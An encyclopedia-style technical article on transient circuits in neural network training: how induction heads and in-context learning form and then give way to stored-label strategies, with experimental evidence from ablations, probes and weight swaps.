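# Transient circuits: structure that forms and then disappears while a neural network is trained

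## What it means for a circuit to form and disappear

A transient circuit is a mechanism that forms inside a neural network during training, drives part of the network's behaviour for a time, and then disappears or takes on another role before training ends. In the best-studied case, a small network first answers using the examples in its input and later using associations stored in its weights. Transient circuits are studied in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it.

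### Training and checkpoints

A neural network computes its output from its input by means of a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training begins with random weights. The network processes a batch of examples, and a loss function scores how wrong the outputs are. For a language model, which predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Gradient descent then works out how the loss would change with each weight and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. With $\theta$ for the weights, $L$ for the loss, $\eta$ for the step size and $\lambda$ for a small constant, one step is

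$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta) - \eta\lambda\,\theta.$$

The last term is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss (with other optimisers the two differ somewhat). If two mechanisms lower the loss equally well, weight decay favours the one that needs smaller weights. It also tends to erode a mechanism that no longer lowers the loss, because no gradient rebuilds it. Even when $\lambda$ is zero, later updates can overwrite a mechanism that was useful earlier in the run.

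Researchers track these changes using checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Each model size in the Pythia family of open language models has 154 checkpoints, from the initial random weights to the weights after 300 billion tokens of text. Xu (2026) notes in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* that the first public checkpoint of OLMoE, another open model, comes only after 20 billion tokens. If a circuit forms and disappears before the first checkpoint, or between two checkpoints, none of the saved weights will contain it.

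A behaviour or mechanism is transient if it grows and later declines within one training run while the training loss keeps falling. The condition on the loss excludes runs that break down, where the network gets worse at everything.

### Transformers and circuits

Nearly all the work on transient circuits concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer holds one vector of numbers for each position in its input. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, but every layer reads from it and adds a result back in. A standard layer has two parts, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms each position's vector separately. Leaving out some rescaling,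 layer $\ell$ computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Only attention moves information between positions. Each attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel. A head computes three smaller vectors at every position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The match between the query at position $t$ and the key at an earlier position $s$ sets an attention weight $a_{t,s}$, and the head adds a weighted sum of the values to the stream at $t$:

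$$a_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_t = W_O \sum_s a_{t,s}\, v_s.$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, the softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one, and the matrix $W_O$ maps the result back into the residual stream. The queries and keys determine where information comes from, and the values determine what information is moved.

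A circuit is a set of these components whose joint computation produces a particular behaviour. A suggestive attention pattern is not enough to establish one, because a head can attend to the right place without the output depending on it. The standard evidence is an intervention. In an ablation, the researcher removes a component's output or overwrites it, with zeros, with an average, or with the output that the component gave on some other input, and lets the rest of the network run as usual. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the effect of overwriting a set of components $S$ on an input $x$ as

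$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big),$$

where $f$ is the network, $\tilde h_S$ the replacement and $M$ a measure of performance, such as the score of the correct answer. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it carries activations from a corrupted input. Real circuits seldom pass both tests cleanly while staying small. Barez and colleagues put the typical share of behavioural variance that a circuit explains at 60–80%, and redundant pathways can hide the importance of a component that really does contribute.

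### The induction circuit

Given the sequence A B C D A, a reader who expects patterns to repeat will guess that B comes next. A transformer with two attention layers can make the same prediction using two heads.

The head in the first layer is a previous-token head. At each position, it attends to the position just before and copies that token's identity forward. After the first layer, the stream at the position of B therefore encodes both that the current token is B and that the token before it was A.

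The head in the second layer is the induction head. At the final A, its query matches the keys of positions where the previous token was A. The position of B has such a key, so the induction head attends there, reads the identity of the token at that position, and raises the probability of B as the next output. Elhage and colleagues describe this as shifting the keys by one token, so that a search for A finds the token that followed it.

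The circuit needs two layers because the key at B has to contain information about the token before B, which an earlier layer must put there. One-layer networks are limited to skip-trigrams, learned rules of the form "if A occurred somewhere earlier and the current token is B, then C is likely". Each rule covers only specific tokens, whereas the induction circuit works for any A and B, including random tokens that never appeared together in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use repeated random sequences to define induction heads in models of any size. The circuit can also make predictions worse. When they tested language models on the opening of *Harry Potter*, models with induction heads had a higher loss on "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" than they had before the heads formed, because "Mrs" had twice preceded "Dursley".

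### Answers from the context and answers from the weights

Induction is a simple form of in-context learning (ICL), in which a model answers by using examples in its input, with no change to its weights. The alternative is in-weights learning (IWL), in which the model answers from associations stored in its weights during training. Ordinary text mixes the two thoroughly, so researchers build artificial tasks to separate them.

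Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, used images of handwritten characters, each class of character having one fixed label throughout training. The network receives several image–label pairs and then a query image, whose label it must supply. Suppose character X always has label 24 and character Y always has label 25. A training sequence in its shortest form is then

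X 24, Y 25, X → ?

and the right output is 24. An induction circuit gets there by finding the earlier X and copying what followed. A network that has stored the pairing of X with 24 gets there without using the pair in the input. The training loss cannot distinguish the two, and it can go on falling while the network switches completely from one to the other.

Now swap the labels, which never happens in training:

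X 25, Y 24, X → ?

In-context learning gives 25 and stored knowledge gives 24. This test is out-of-distribution, meaning that its sequences are unlike those in the training data. Two other tests each isolate one strategy. The first gives the characters the arbitrary labels 0 and 1, which makes the stored pairings useless, so only ICL can beat chance. The second leaves both X and its label out of the context, so ICL has nothing to copy and only IWL can beat chance. A hybrid strategy, context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), uses stored associations to pick the right label from among those in the input. On the swapped sequence, a CIWL network outputs 24, as a pure IWL network would, so the swapped test can show that ICL no longer dominates but can't by itself show what has replaced it.

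### Three meanings of "disappear"

If a network passes the 0-and-1 test at an early checkpoint and fails it at a later one, the behaviour has gone. That doesn't establish what happened to the circuit, which could have "disappeared" in at least three senses.

In suppression, a behaviour stops appearing although the structure that supported it remains. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then continued training on sequences that used only half of the grammar's rules. The share of deleted rules in the networks' output soon dropped from about a half to nearly zero. Internally, the networks still treated a deleted rule and its permitted equivalents as the same thing, and this began to break down only after orders of magnitude more training.

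Behavioural tests are poor at detecting suppression. Kaleem (2026) showed this in *Compared to What?* by building language models whose internal state was known in advance. The models learned the birth cities of fictional people and were then trained to forget some of them, with the lower layers frozen so that the facts had to survive there. Kaleem compared these models with others that had never seen the facts, using a score on which 0.5 means a test cannot tell the two apart and values near 0 or 1 mean it separates them well. Questions about the birth cities scored between 0.51 and 0.58, while tests that involved inspecting the models' internals or retraining them scored between 0.65 and 1.00.

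Components can also survive and take on another role. To show this, a researcher has to locate the change, for example by repeating ablations across checkpoints. In the small transformers of *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points at the end of training, but at earlier checkpoints those heads had helped lower the loss through that path. Weight swaps are more decisive. The researcher combines one part of the network from one checkpoint with the rest from another, then checks which part determines the behaviour. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, using a two-layer transformer that moved from ICL to CIWL. Putting the final second layer into earlier checkpoints hardly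 altered their behaviour once the circuit had first formed, whereas holding the first layer fixed stopped the change of strategy. The first-layer heads had switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position, so the induction circuit was gone even though the induction heads remained.

Erasure, the loss of the supporting structure from the weights, is the hardest of the three to establish because it requires showing that something is absent. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from the network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, and a probe may fail only because the information has taken a form it cannot read. Researchers can also run a relearning test, in which they train the network briefly on related material and check whether the lost ability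 returns faster than it arises in a network that never had it.

Probes and relearning tests can disagree. When Kaleem applied two published unlearning methods to a language model of 0.6 billion parameters, probes found roughly as little trace of the facts as in a model that had never seen them, but the treated models relearned the facts faster. The gap was large for one method (0.82 on the same scale) and modest for the other (0.58 to 0.61). A claim of erasure therefore needs both kinds of evidence, each measured against a network that never had the structure. These facts were removed deliberately, and a circuit lost in ordinary training may behave differently. Relearning is probably also harder to interpret for circuits. If the second-layer heads of an induction circuit are still in place, in-context learning could return quickly because only the first-layer half needs rebuilding, so a quick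 return would not prove that the whole circuit had remained in the network.

### Induction heads and the assumption of persistence

Much of the interest in when circuits form comes from the work of Olsson and colleagues, who followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Early in training, the gap was under 0.15 nats (units of loss calculated with the natural logarithm). Within a narrow window, roughly from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, it rose to about 0.4 nats and stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a small bump. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed neither the rise nor the bump.

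Things that happen together need not cause each other, so the team also intervened. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models destroyed almost all of their in-context learning. In another experiment they changed the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key with the key of the token before it,

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1},$$

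where training sets $\alpha$ for each head and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing share between 0 and 1. This "smeared key" does the previous-token head's work for free. One-layer models with the change acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual. For the largest models there were no ablations, and the evidence there remained mostly correlational.

The score stays flat after the jump, but this does not show that a network keeps the induction heads it first acquired. Olsson and colleagues warned that a constant score does not imply a constant mechanism, and that their case was stronger for the moment of formation than for the end of training. In three models of about a billion parameters, Xu later found that the induction heads present at formation and those present at the end overlapped by only about a third.

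Much of the field nonetheless assumed that an ability would persist as long as the loss kept falling. The common practice of training small models on far more data than their size would call for, so that they perform well and take little compute to run, relies on this assumption. Singh and colleagues made the assumption explicit in 2023 and showed that it can fail. In their transformers, in-context learning emerged and then gave way to the use of stored labels while the training loss was still falling.

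## In-context learning that gives way to stored labels

The 2023 experiment was a much longer run of an earlier one. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied which properties of the training data lead a transformer to learn from its context when it could also memorise. They trained for 500,000 steps, and with the most favourable data, in-context learning (ICL) appeared and did not visibly fade. Singh and colleagues used the same settings but trained for up to 50 million steps, and found that ICL peaked and then slowly disappeared.

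### The training task and the two tests

Both teams used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each character by 20 different people. In their default setting, Singh and colleagues trained on 1,600 characters, or classes, each with its own permanent label. A training sequence has eight image–label pairs and then a query image. Three of the pairs come from the query's class and three from a second class, so the network can't succeed by giving the most common label in the context. With a letter standing for each class, a sequence might be

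Y 24, X 23, A 0, X 23, Y 24, Y 24, B 1, X 23, X → ?

The answer is 23 whether the network copies the label or has stored it. The Xs are usually different drawings of the same character, so the network usually can't find a match just by looking for an identical image.

The network had 12 layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream, and was trained jointly with an image encoder. Each training step used 32 sequences. Even the longest run covered only about 1.6 × 10⁹ of the roughly 2 × 10²⁷ possible sequences, so memorising whole sequences would have been useless. The network could feasibly memorise the image–label pairs, because there were only 32,000 of them and each image served as the query about 50,000 times in the longest run.

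The 0-and-1 test of ICL assigns its two labels at random for each sequence:

Y 1, X 0, Y 1, Y 1, X 0, X 0, X 0, Y 1, X → ?

Here the answer is 0. The score compares only the network's outputs for 0 and 1, so chance is 50%. The test for in-weights learning (IWL) has no example of the query's class in the context:

A 0, C 2, F 5, B 1, Y 24, D 3, H 7, G 6, X → ?

The answer is 23 again, and a guess among all the labels is right once in 1,600 times.

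As in-context learning (ICL) faded, the training loss kept falling and accuracy on training sequences was 100%. The score for in-weights learning (IWL) rose, but very slowly. Singh and colleagues suspected that the IWL test was missing something because it left the correct label out of the context, while training sequences always included it. When they put the correct label into the test context beside an unrelated image, the networks did better. Their later work confirmed that, at least in a two-layer network, the end state is a hybrid strategy called context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) rather than pure IWL.

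The 0-and-1 test is also lenient on ICL, since neither of the two answers it compares is a stored label. In some extra runs with fixed image features from a pretrained encoder, the team applied the stricter swapped-label test. Networks trained on 1,600 classes never followed the context more than half the time. Networks trained on 12,800 classes did for a while, but then their score fell. So a network can pass the 0-and-1 test when it would already choose the stored label in most direct conflicts with the context.

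### Why the earlier runs looked stable

Chan and colleagues had experimented with burstiness, the tendency of an item to appear in clusters. For example, a word that is rare overall may occur ten times on one page. In their bursty sequences, the query's class appeared three times in the context. For the other sequences, they drew the pairs at random. Training on a larger share of bursty sequences led to more ICL and less IWL.

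*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) splits burstiness into two quantities that apply to ordinary text: how often a pair of tokens A B precedes another A in the same context, and how often B then follows again. Bursty sequences raise both. This repetition also helps the attention pattern needed for ICL form faster. In *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), repetition within a context made ICL emerge about four times sooner, while repetition across training sequences made it emerge about twice as soon, although too much repetition produced strategies that generalised badly. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) have since proved that ICL depends on the data in this way for attention-only transformers on a broad class of lookup tasks.

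Chan and colleagues saw ICL decline in some runs where fewer of the sequences were bursty. If the context holds no example of the query's class, ICL can't lower the loss, and the network has to store labels to do well on those sequences. This explains their result, but not why ICL also faded in the default setting of 2023, where every sequence was bursty and ICL was enough to solve the whole training task.

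Chan and colleagues observed only the first 500,000 steps, a hundredth of the length of the later run. ICL in this setting was still rising toward its peak at that point.

### The effect of the data

Increasing the number of classes strengthened ICL in both studies. Chan and colleagues went from 100 classes to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the characters. ICL improved each time, while IWL got worse. In the longer runs, ICL still declined, but more slowly when there were more classes.

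Going from 10 to 20 images per class raised the peak but made the decline steeper. To separate the effect of images per class from that of the number of classes, Singh and colleagues held the number of image–label pairs at 256,000 and compared 12,800 classes of 20 images each with 1,600 classes of 160 images each. With more classes, the peak was higher and the decline gentler. They suggest that this is because the network sees each class an eighth as often, and so has less opportunity to store its label.

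Real data are seldom spread evenly over classes. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the class of rank $x$ appears with probability

$$p(x) \propto x^{-\alpha}.$$

An exponent $\alpha$ of 0 makes all classes equally common, and natural languages have an exponent close to 1. Chan and colleagues found a "sweet spot" at 1, where a single network had both ICL and stored labels for the most common classes. Singh and colleagues found that whether a network has both depends on when training stops. At exponent 1, ICL peaked much later and declined gradually afterward, but it was still disappearing. At exponent 2, ICL never appeared. The two exponents differ so much because, with 1,600 classes, the ten most common make up about 37% of draws at exponent 1 and about 94% at exponent 2. At exponent 2, a network can therefore solve nearly the whole task by storing ten labels, which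 is easy.

The training schedule may explain part of the protection that Zipfian data appears to give ICL, seen in its gentle decline. The schedule shrinks updates with the inverse square root of the number of steps, so by step 50 million they are less than a hundredth of their maximum size. If ICL peaks late, it declines while the whole network is changing more slowly.

The dependence on variety also holds in a very different task. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes a single attention layer followed by an MLP, trained to classify points on a sphere when each context follows one of $m$ labelling rules. With two rules, the network seems to have stored them immediately. With 4, 8 or 16, ICL appeared and then faded, and with 512 or more it was much more persistent. Small transformers trained on Omniglot broadly show the same pattern, with an exception. Singh and colleagues returned to the subject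 in 2025 and trained a two-layer network with MLPs on 12,800 classes of five drawings each. ICL faded and then came back, so a decline during training doesn't guarantee that ICL will be gone at the end.

### Deeper networks and other inputs

Depth made no consistent difference. The 18-layer network had a lower ICL peak than the 12-layer one, and ICL declined at a similar rate in both. Adding layers does not look like a remedy for this decline, at least in networks this small.

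To check that the effect wasn't peculiar to drawings, Singh and colleagues replaced the images with token embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent its vocabulary. They took these from the four sizes of Meta's LLaMA models and grouped similar vectors into 3,200 classes of five. One class contained the tokens for Britain, England, Madrid, Spanish and *Espagne*. ICL was more fragile with these inputs. It never appeared from at least one random initialisation, and where it did appear, it peaked lower and declined sooner. It faded on all eight datasets that the team built this way. Although the vectors came from language models, the task was still to label a query after eight labelled examples, which is very different from predicting text.

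Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, studied a setting closer to natural language. They tested whether the internal activations of MultiBERT checkpoints, from a set of models trained to fill in missing words, distinguished nouns from adjectives in sentences of the form "The *noun* is *adjective*". To rule out stored knowledge of the words, they put random vectors in both slots, which left position in the sentence as the only clue. A probe's accuracy on these sentences rose sharply early in training and then dropped to chance. They call the ability to handle such meaningless tokens structural ICL. It is narrower than the ability in the Omniglot experiments, and it disappeared much faster than the models' general use of context.

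### Regularisation, and grokking in reverse

The most effective remedy that Singh and colleagues found in 2023 was L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. As they strengthened the penalty, in-context learning (ICL) declined more slowly, until it held steady for as long as they trained. In some of these runs, in-weights learning (IWL) rose and fell instead. At penalties above 0.0001, however, ICL became transient again and IWL did not develop.

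They infer that the ICL circuit needs smaller weights than the circuit for stored labels. This seems plausible, since the same matching and copying rule works for every class, whereas storing labels requires something extra for each one. But L2 regularisation does not preserve every form of ICL. When Anand and colleagues tried it on a synthetic version of their noun-and-adjective task with a steeply skewed vocabulary, the networks still failed on rare and random tokens. Resetting the token embeddings every 1,000 steps early in training did work, because the network could not rely on what the embeddings had stored.

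Singh and colleagues describe the loss of ICL as the opposite of grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later switches to a general solution. When ICL is lost, the general solution comes first. Weight penalties can help a grokking network move to the general solution, and they keep the Omniglot networks from losing it. Both effects would follow if the general solution had the smaller weights.

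This is not an exact reversal of grokking, though. Before grokking, a network that has memorised its examples does badly on new examples of the same task. The Omniglot networks are rarely trained on the same sequence twice, and they still answer new training-style sequences correctly after ICL has gone. Their late solution is less general only on kinds of sequence that training never included, such as those with reassigned labels, and on the IWL test ICL fails instead.

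### Do the two strategies compete for resources?

Singh and colleagues proposed that in-context learning (ICL) fades because its circuit competes with the circuit for stored labels, perhaps for space in the residual stream. If so, a wider stream should ease the competition. In their experiments, wider networks did have higher ICL peaks and slower declines.

They acknowledge that greater width might simply make a network better at ICL, as it made these networks better at IWL, without changing how the two interact. To check, they trained networks of different widths on data that only ICL could solve, and others on data that only IWL could solve. Greater width consistently helped IWL but did not consistently help ICL. Since ICL on its own gained little, they concluded that its gains in the mixed task came from weaker competition with IWL.

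Selective weight decay supported the same conclusion. ICL still faded when the team applied weight decay only to the attention layers, but it lasted longer when they applied it to the MLP layers or to the image encoder. Earlier research had located stored facts largely in MLP layers, which suggests that weight decay there prolonged ICL by hindering the storage of labels.

These results are good evidence that the growth of stored labels drives the decline of ICL, but much weaker evidence for a shortage of *space*. The ICL-only control relies on ICL developing the same way alone as in the mixed task, which the 2025 experiments undermine. Two-layer networks trained on data that only ICL could solve got stuck for a long time, whereas ICL emerged quickly on the mixed data. Something about the mixed task helps ICL form, and greater width may strengthen this effect. The IWL-only control has a similar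 problem, because it measures a strategy that the mixed task hardly produces. After a very long run, the two-layer network scored 0.08% on the pure IWL test, where chance is about 0.008%.

The weight-decay result doesn't settle the matter either, because slowing the storage of labels would prolong ICL even in a network with plenty of room for both circuits. Once such a network can answer nearly every query from stored labels, little loss remains for ICL to reduce, so the gradient does little to maintain the ICL circuit and later updates can damage it. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) poses a more radical challenge by deriving transience in models with fixed features, which cannot learn circuits.

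### Why stored labels win in the end

Competition of any kind explains the decline only if something tips the balance towards stored labels. This needs explaining, because both strategies reach perfect accuracy on the training task. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the cause lies in the way attention finds a match. If $m$ of $n$ items in the context match the query, and their attention scores exceed the others by $\Delta$, the share of attention that goes to the matching items is

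$$\frac{m\,e^{\Delta}}{m\,e^{\Delta} + (n-m)}.$$

This is below 1 for any finite $\Delta$. With three matches among eight and a gap of 5, about 1% of the attention goes to the wrong items. That seldom changes the answer, but the loss depends on the probability the network gives the correct label, so training can still lower the loss by reducing even this small amount of misplaced attention. Stored labels don't depend on how closely two drawings resemble each other.

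The team tested a closely related idea in 2025 by making the matching image in the context identical to the query. Each class still had 20 drawings, so storing labels was no easier than before. In the two-layer network, ICL emerged and stayed. In the 12-layer setup from 2023, ICL showed no sign of declining. This is weaker evidence, because the comparison run without exact copies had not fully lost ICL by then either.

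Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, found much the same in their own Omniglot experiments. Exact copies made ICL stronger and less transient, and one copy in the context was enough, which suggests that the quality of the match can matter more than heavy burstiness. They argue that an induction circuit needs both a way to recognise similar items and a previous-token head, and that neither is much use without the other. Exact copies make recognition trivial, so the previous-token head can develop straight away. This explains well why ICL emerges more strongly, but the leak in attention better explains why it lasts.

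Making stored knowledge less reliable should also favour ICL. In the synthetic task of Anand and colleagues, 10% of the words could be either a noun or an adjective, so a network that relied on memory alone could be right at most 95% of the time. ICL never emerged without this ambiguity. When the ambiguity was present, the networks still used context to some extent for familiar words at the end of training under most word distributions, even without a weight penalty. The exception was the most skewed distribution, where the networks memorised the common words and failed on the rare ones.

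## How one circuit is converted into another

Experiments in 2023 showed that in-context learning (ICL) can fade, but they used 12-layer networks, which are too large for the change to be traced part by part. In 2025, Singh and colleagues reproduced the fading in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs, about the smallest network that can contain an induction circuit. When this network changed from ICL to context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), the second-layer heads carried over and the first-layer heads took on a new role.

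### Four tests on one example

The network has eight heads in each layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Each training sequence contains two image–label pairs and a query image. The images again come from Omniglot, but rotations and flips bring the number of classes to 12,800. One pair always shares the query's class, so the network can solve every training sequence either by copying the label from the context or by recalling one it has stored.

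Suppose that characters X, Y and Z have the permanent labels 24, 25 and 26, and that the query is an X. The team used four kinds of test sequence that never occur in training. Each strategy has its own pattern of answers:

| Sequence type | Example | ICL | CIWL | Pure in-weights learning (IWL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | X 24, Y 25, X → ? | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| ICL test | X 0, Y 1, X → ? | 0 | guess | guess |
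| IWL test | Y 25, Z 26, X → ? | guess | guess | 24 |
| CIWL test | Y 24, Z 26, X → ? | guess | 24 | 24 |
| Flip test | X 25, Y 24, X → ? | 25 | 24 | 24 |

In every test except the IWL test, the score compares only the outputs for the two labels in the context, so chance is 50%. The IWL score covers all 12,800 labels.

Passing the CIWL test isn't enough to identify CIWL, because a network that had memorised every label outright would pass both that test and the IWL test. The two-layer network reached 98.7% on the CIWL test but stayed close to chance on the IWL test, even in a run 16 times as long as the main one. It can therefore use its stored knowledge that X goes with 24 only when 24 appears somewhere in the context.

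ICL appeared early, and from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences the network had both strategies at once. The Flip test shows which one the network uses when they conflict. Its score, the share of answers that follow the context, peaked early, then fell past 50% to zero.

The network does have a trace of pure IWL. When the team removed every attention head, leaving only the direct path from the input to the output, the network still ranked the right label above a wrong one 62.5% of the time. But this path contributes little to the final behaviour, since cutting it while leaving the heads intact lowered the CIWL score by only two percentage points.

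### How the hybrid strategy works

CIWL amounts to a large set of skip-trigrams, one for each class: if 24 appeared earlier and the current item is an X, output 24. From the query's position, the second-layer heads attend to the label that the query's class had in training, whichever image is beside it now, and copy that label to the output. To check the copying, the team switched off all but one of the second-layer heads at a time and manually set the remaining head's attention to each of the two labels. For every head, the output followed the attention almost perfectly.

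The network has to store 12,800 of these rules in eight heads of eight dimensions each. On average, the heads look alike and each puts only about 80% of its attention on the right label, but their attention can differ considerably on individual sequences. Sharpening a single head's attention improved that head's performance on its own but often made the full network perform worse. Singh and colleagues suggest, on evidence they call preliminary, that the rules are in superposition, meaning that they overlap and are spread over several heads, so that the heads partly correct one another's errors. Induction heads behaved more simply in a network that only had to learn ICL. *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, an earlier study by the same group, found that the strongest head alone scored about 98%, as did the other heads together.

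The first layer has almost no direct effect on the output. Cutting its path there lowered the CIWL score from 98.7% to 98.5%. Its indirect effect is large, because the second-layer heads compute their queries, keys and values from a residual stream that includes whatever the first layer has added. The team removed the first layer's contribution from one of these three at a time and left the other two as they were:

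| First layer's contribution removed from | CIWL accuracy |
|---|---|
| nothing | 98.7% |
| queries | 95.4% |
| values | 59.3% |
| keys | 57.5% |

The relevant query comes from the position of the query image, and the relevant keys and values come from the positions of the labels. The first layer's important computation therefore seems to happen at the label positions.

CIWL doesn't need this arrangement. A one-layer network trained on the same data learned CIWL just as well as the two-layer network, but never showed ICL. ICL needs two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes, the label to be copied and the query share no information at the start. The connection between X and 24, by contrast, is the same in every training sequence, so a single layer's weights can store it. The two-layer network still uses its first layer for CIWL, probably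 because CIWL shares its second layer with ICL.

### Same second layer, different first layer

The Flip sequence X 25, Y 24, X → ? illustrates the conversion. While ICL dominates, heads in the first layer attend from each label to the image before it and copy information about that image to the label's position. The position of 25 then carries information about X, and the position of 24 about Y. In the second layer, the query from the final X matches the key at 25, and the heads copy 25 to the output.

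By the end of training, the first-layer heads attend from each label to the label's own position. The information they add there depends on the label and no longer on the image beside it. The second-layer heads match the information at 24's position with X, because 24 was X's label throughout training. The query therefore matches the key at 24, and the heads copy 24 to the output.

Singh and colleagues think that the first-layer heads learn to turn each label into a typical vector for its class. If so, the second layer compares the query with a description of an image at each label's position under both strategies, and only the source of that description changes, from the image in the context to a stored prototype. The team could not verify this directly, partly because the heads seem to work in superposition.

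Their main evidence that the second layer is reused comes from swapping weights between checkpoints. For the swaps, they divided the network into a first half, containing the input embeddings and the first layer, and a second half, containing the second layer and the matrix that converts the residual stream into label scores.

When earlier checkpoints were given the second half of the final network, ICL still rose and fell after an initial flat stretch. So the second layer that supports CIWL at the end of training can also support ICL when it receives input from an early first layer. When the first half was frozen, scores on all the tests stayed flat, so further training of the second half did not produce the switch from ICL to CIWL.

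These swaps locate the change in the first half, which includes both the label embeddings and the first-layer heads. Because the embeddings also change during training, the swaps alone can't show that the heads are responsible. Attention patterns provide further evidence that the heads changed, since attention from the labels to the preceding images fell as attention from the labels to themselves rose. The team also identified three first-layer heads that attended to the previous position. Removing these heads from checkpoints between about 3 million and 15 million sequences reduced the ICL score to chance. Together, these results are strong evidence that ICL depended on previous-token heads and faded as those heads changed role. It is still unclear how much of the stored knowledge ended up in the heads and how much in the embeddings.

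### Why ICL forms at all

ICL appears first, even though training ends with CIWL. Singh and colleagues tested whether the network has to pass through ICL on the way by preventing the first-layer heads from attending to the previous position throughout training. ICL never appeared, but CIWL developed on nearly the same schedule as usual, so ICL is not a necessary step.

Another possibility is that the random initial weights already contain most of an induction circuit. To test this, the team retrained from the same initial weights with the three previous-token heads switched off from the start. Other heads performed their function instead. ICL still emerged, though slightly later, and faded a little more slowly, so its appearance doesn't depend on a few heads with favorable initial weights.

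Singh and colleagues' explanation is that CIWL helps ICL form. The first clue was the long delay on ICL-only data, in which each sequence assigned its labels at random. The loss got stuck near log 2 (about 0.69), the loss of a network that has learned to answer with one of the two labels in the context but is guessing which.

Their earlier study, *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, had explained this kind of plateau. An induction circuit needs three parts: a first layer that copies the previous item forward, a match between query and key in the second layer, and a step that copies the chosen label to the output. None of them lowers the loss much until the other two work. The team supplied some of these parts artificially while the rest of the network trained, a technique they call clamping. Matching and copying each developed almost smoothly when everything else was supplied,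 but when the parts had to develop together, the loss stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. Having more classes slowed the development of matching, which fits the long plateau on ICL-only data with 12,800 classes.

CIWL can get past the plateau because it also uses matching and copying in the second layer and doesn't depend on previous-token heads. To test whether CIWL helps ICL, Singh and colleagues froze the second half of a network that had finished ordinary training and converged to CIWL, and trained a new first half on ICL-only data. ICL then emerged quickly.

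However, this network had itself gone through a period of ICL, which could have left its second half unusually well suited to ICL. So the team trained another network on sequences like those in the CIWL test, where ICL is useless because the right label is present but the matching image never is. They saved the second half at different times and again trained new first halves on ICL-only data. ICL emerged only with second halves saved after about 10 million to 32 million sequences. The team suspects that those saved later had become too specialised for CIWL.

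The second layer could still support ICL at the end of ordinary training, but it lost this ability in the CIWL-only run. Training on CIWL alone therefore doesn't seem to keep the layer reusable. In ordinary training, it may have stayed reusable because the earlier period of ICL shaped it in a lasting way, or because ordinary training sequences, which always include a matching image, keep it compatible with ICL. Testing whether the second layer of the network with blocked previous-token attention supports ICL could help separate these explanations, because that network trained on ordinary data but never had ICL.

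Whether ICL appears also depends on when the network switches to ordinary sequences. When this training started from early checkpoints of the CIWL-only run, ICL rose and then fell as usual. When it started from later checkpoints, where CIWL was already well developed, ICL never appeared. This makes sense because ICL has little loss left to reduce once CIWL answers nearly every training sequence correctly.

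*Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Across Modalities* (Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in larger networks. Networks with pretrained image encoders learned the stored labels quickly, and ICL didn't emerge. The two-layer network also used a pretrained encoder and did show ICL, but it had many more labels to store. The speed of storage therefore seems to matter more than the encoder itself.

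Singh and colleagues call the relationship between the two strategies "coopetition", a term from game theory for rivals that also cooperate. In their account, ICL appears temporarily if it lowers the loss, lies close to the network's path towards CIWL, and develops faster than CIWL. However, the evidence mostly shows cooperation in one direction. CIWL's second layer helps ICL to form, but blocking ICL hardly affected CIWL.

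### A mathematical model of the switch

To check that these ingredients are enough to produce transience, Singh and colleagues built a model with only four vectors, trained by gradient descent. It extends the model in their earlier study, which had a single mechanism. The loss is

$$L = \big(E_{\text{ICL}} + \mu\big)\,E_{\text{CIWL}} + \alpha\,\lVert a \otimes d\rVert^2,$$

with

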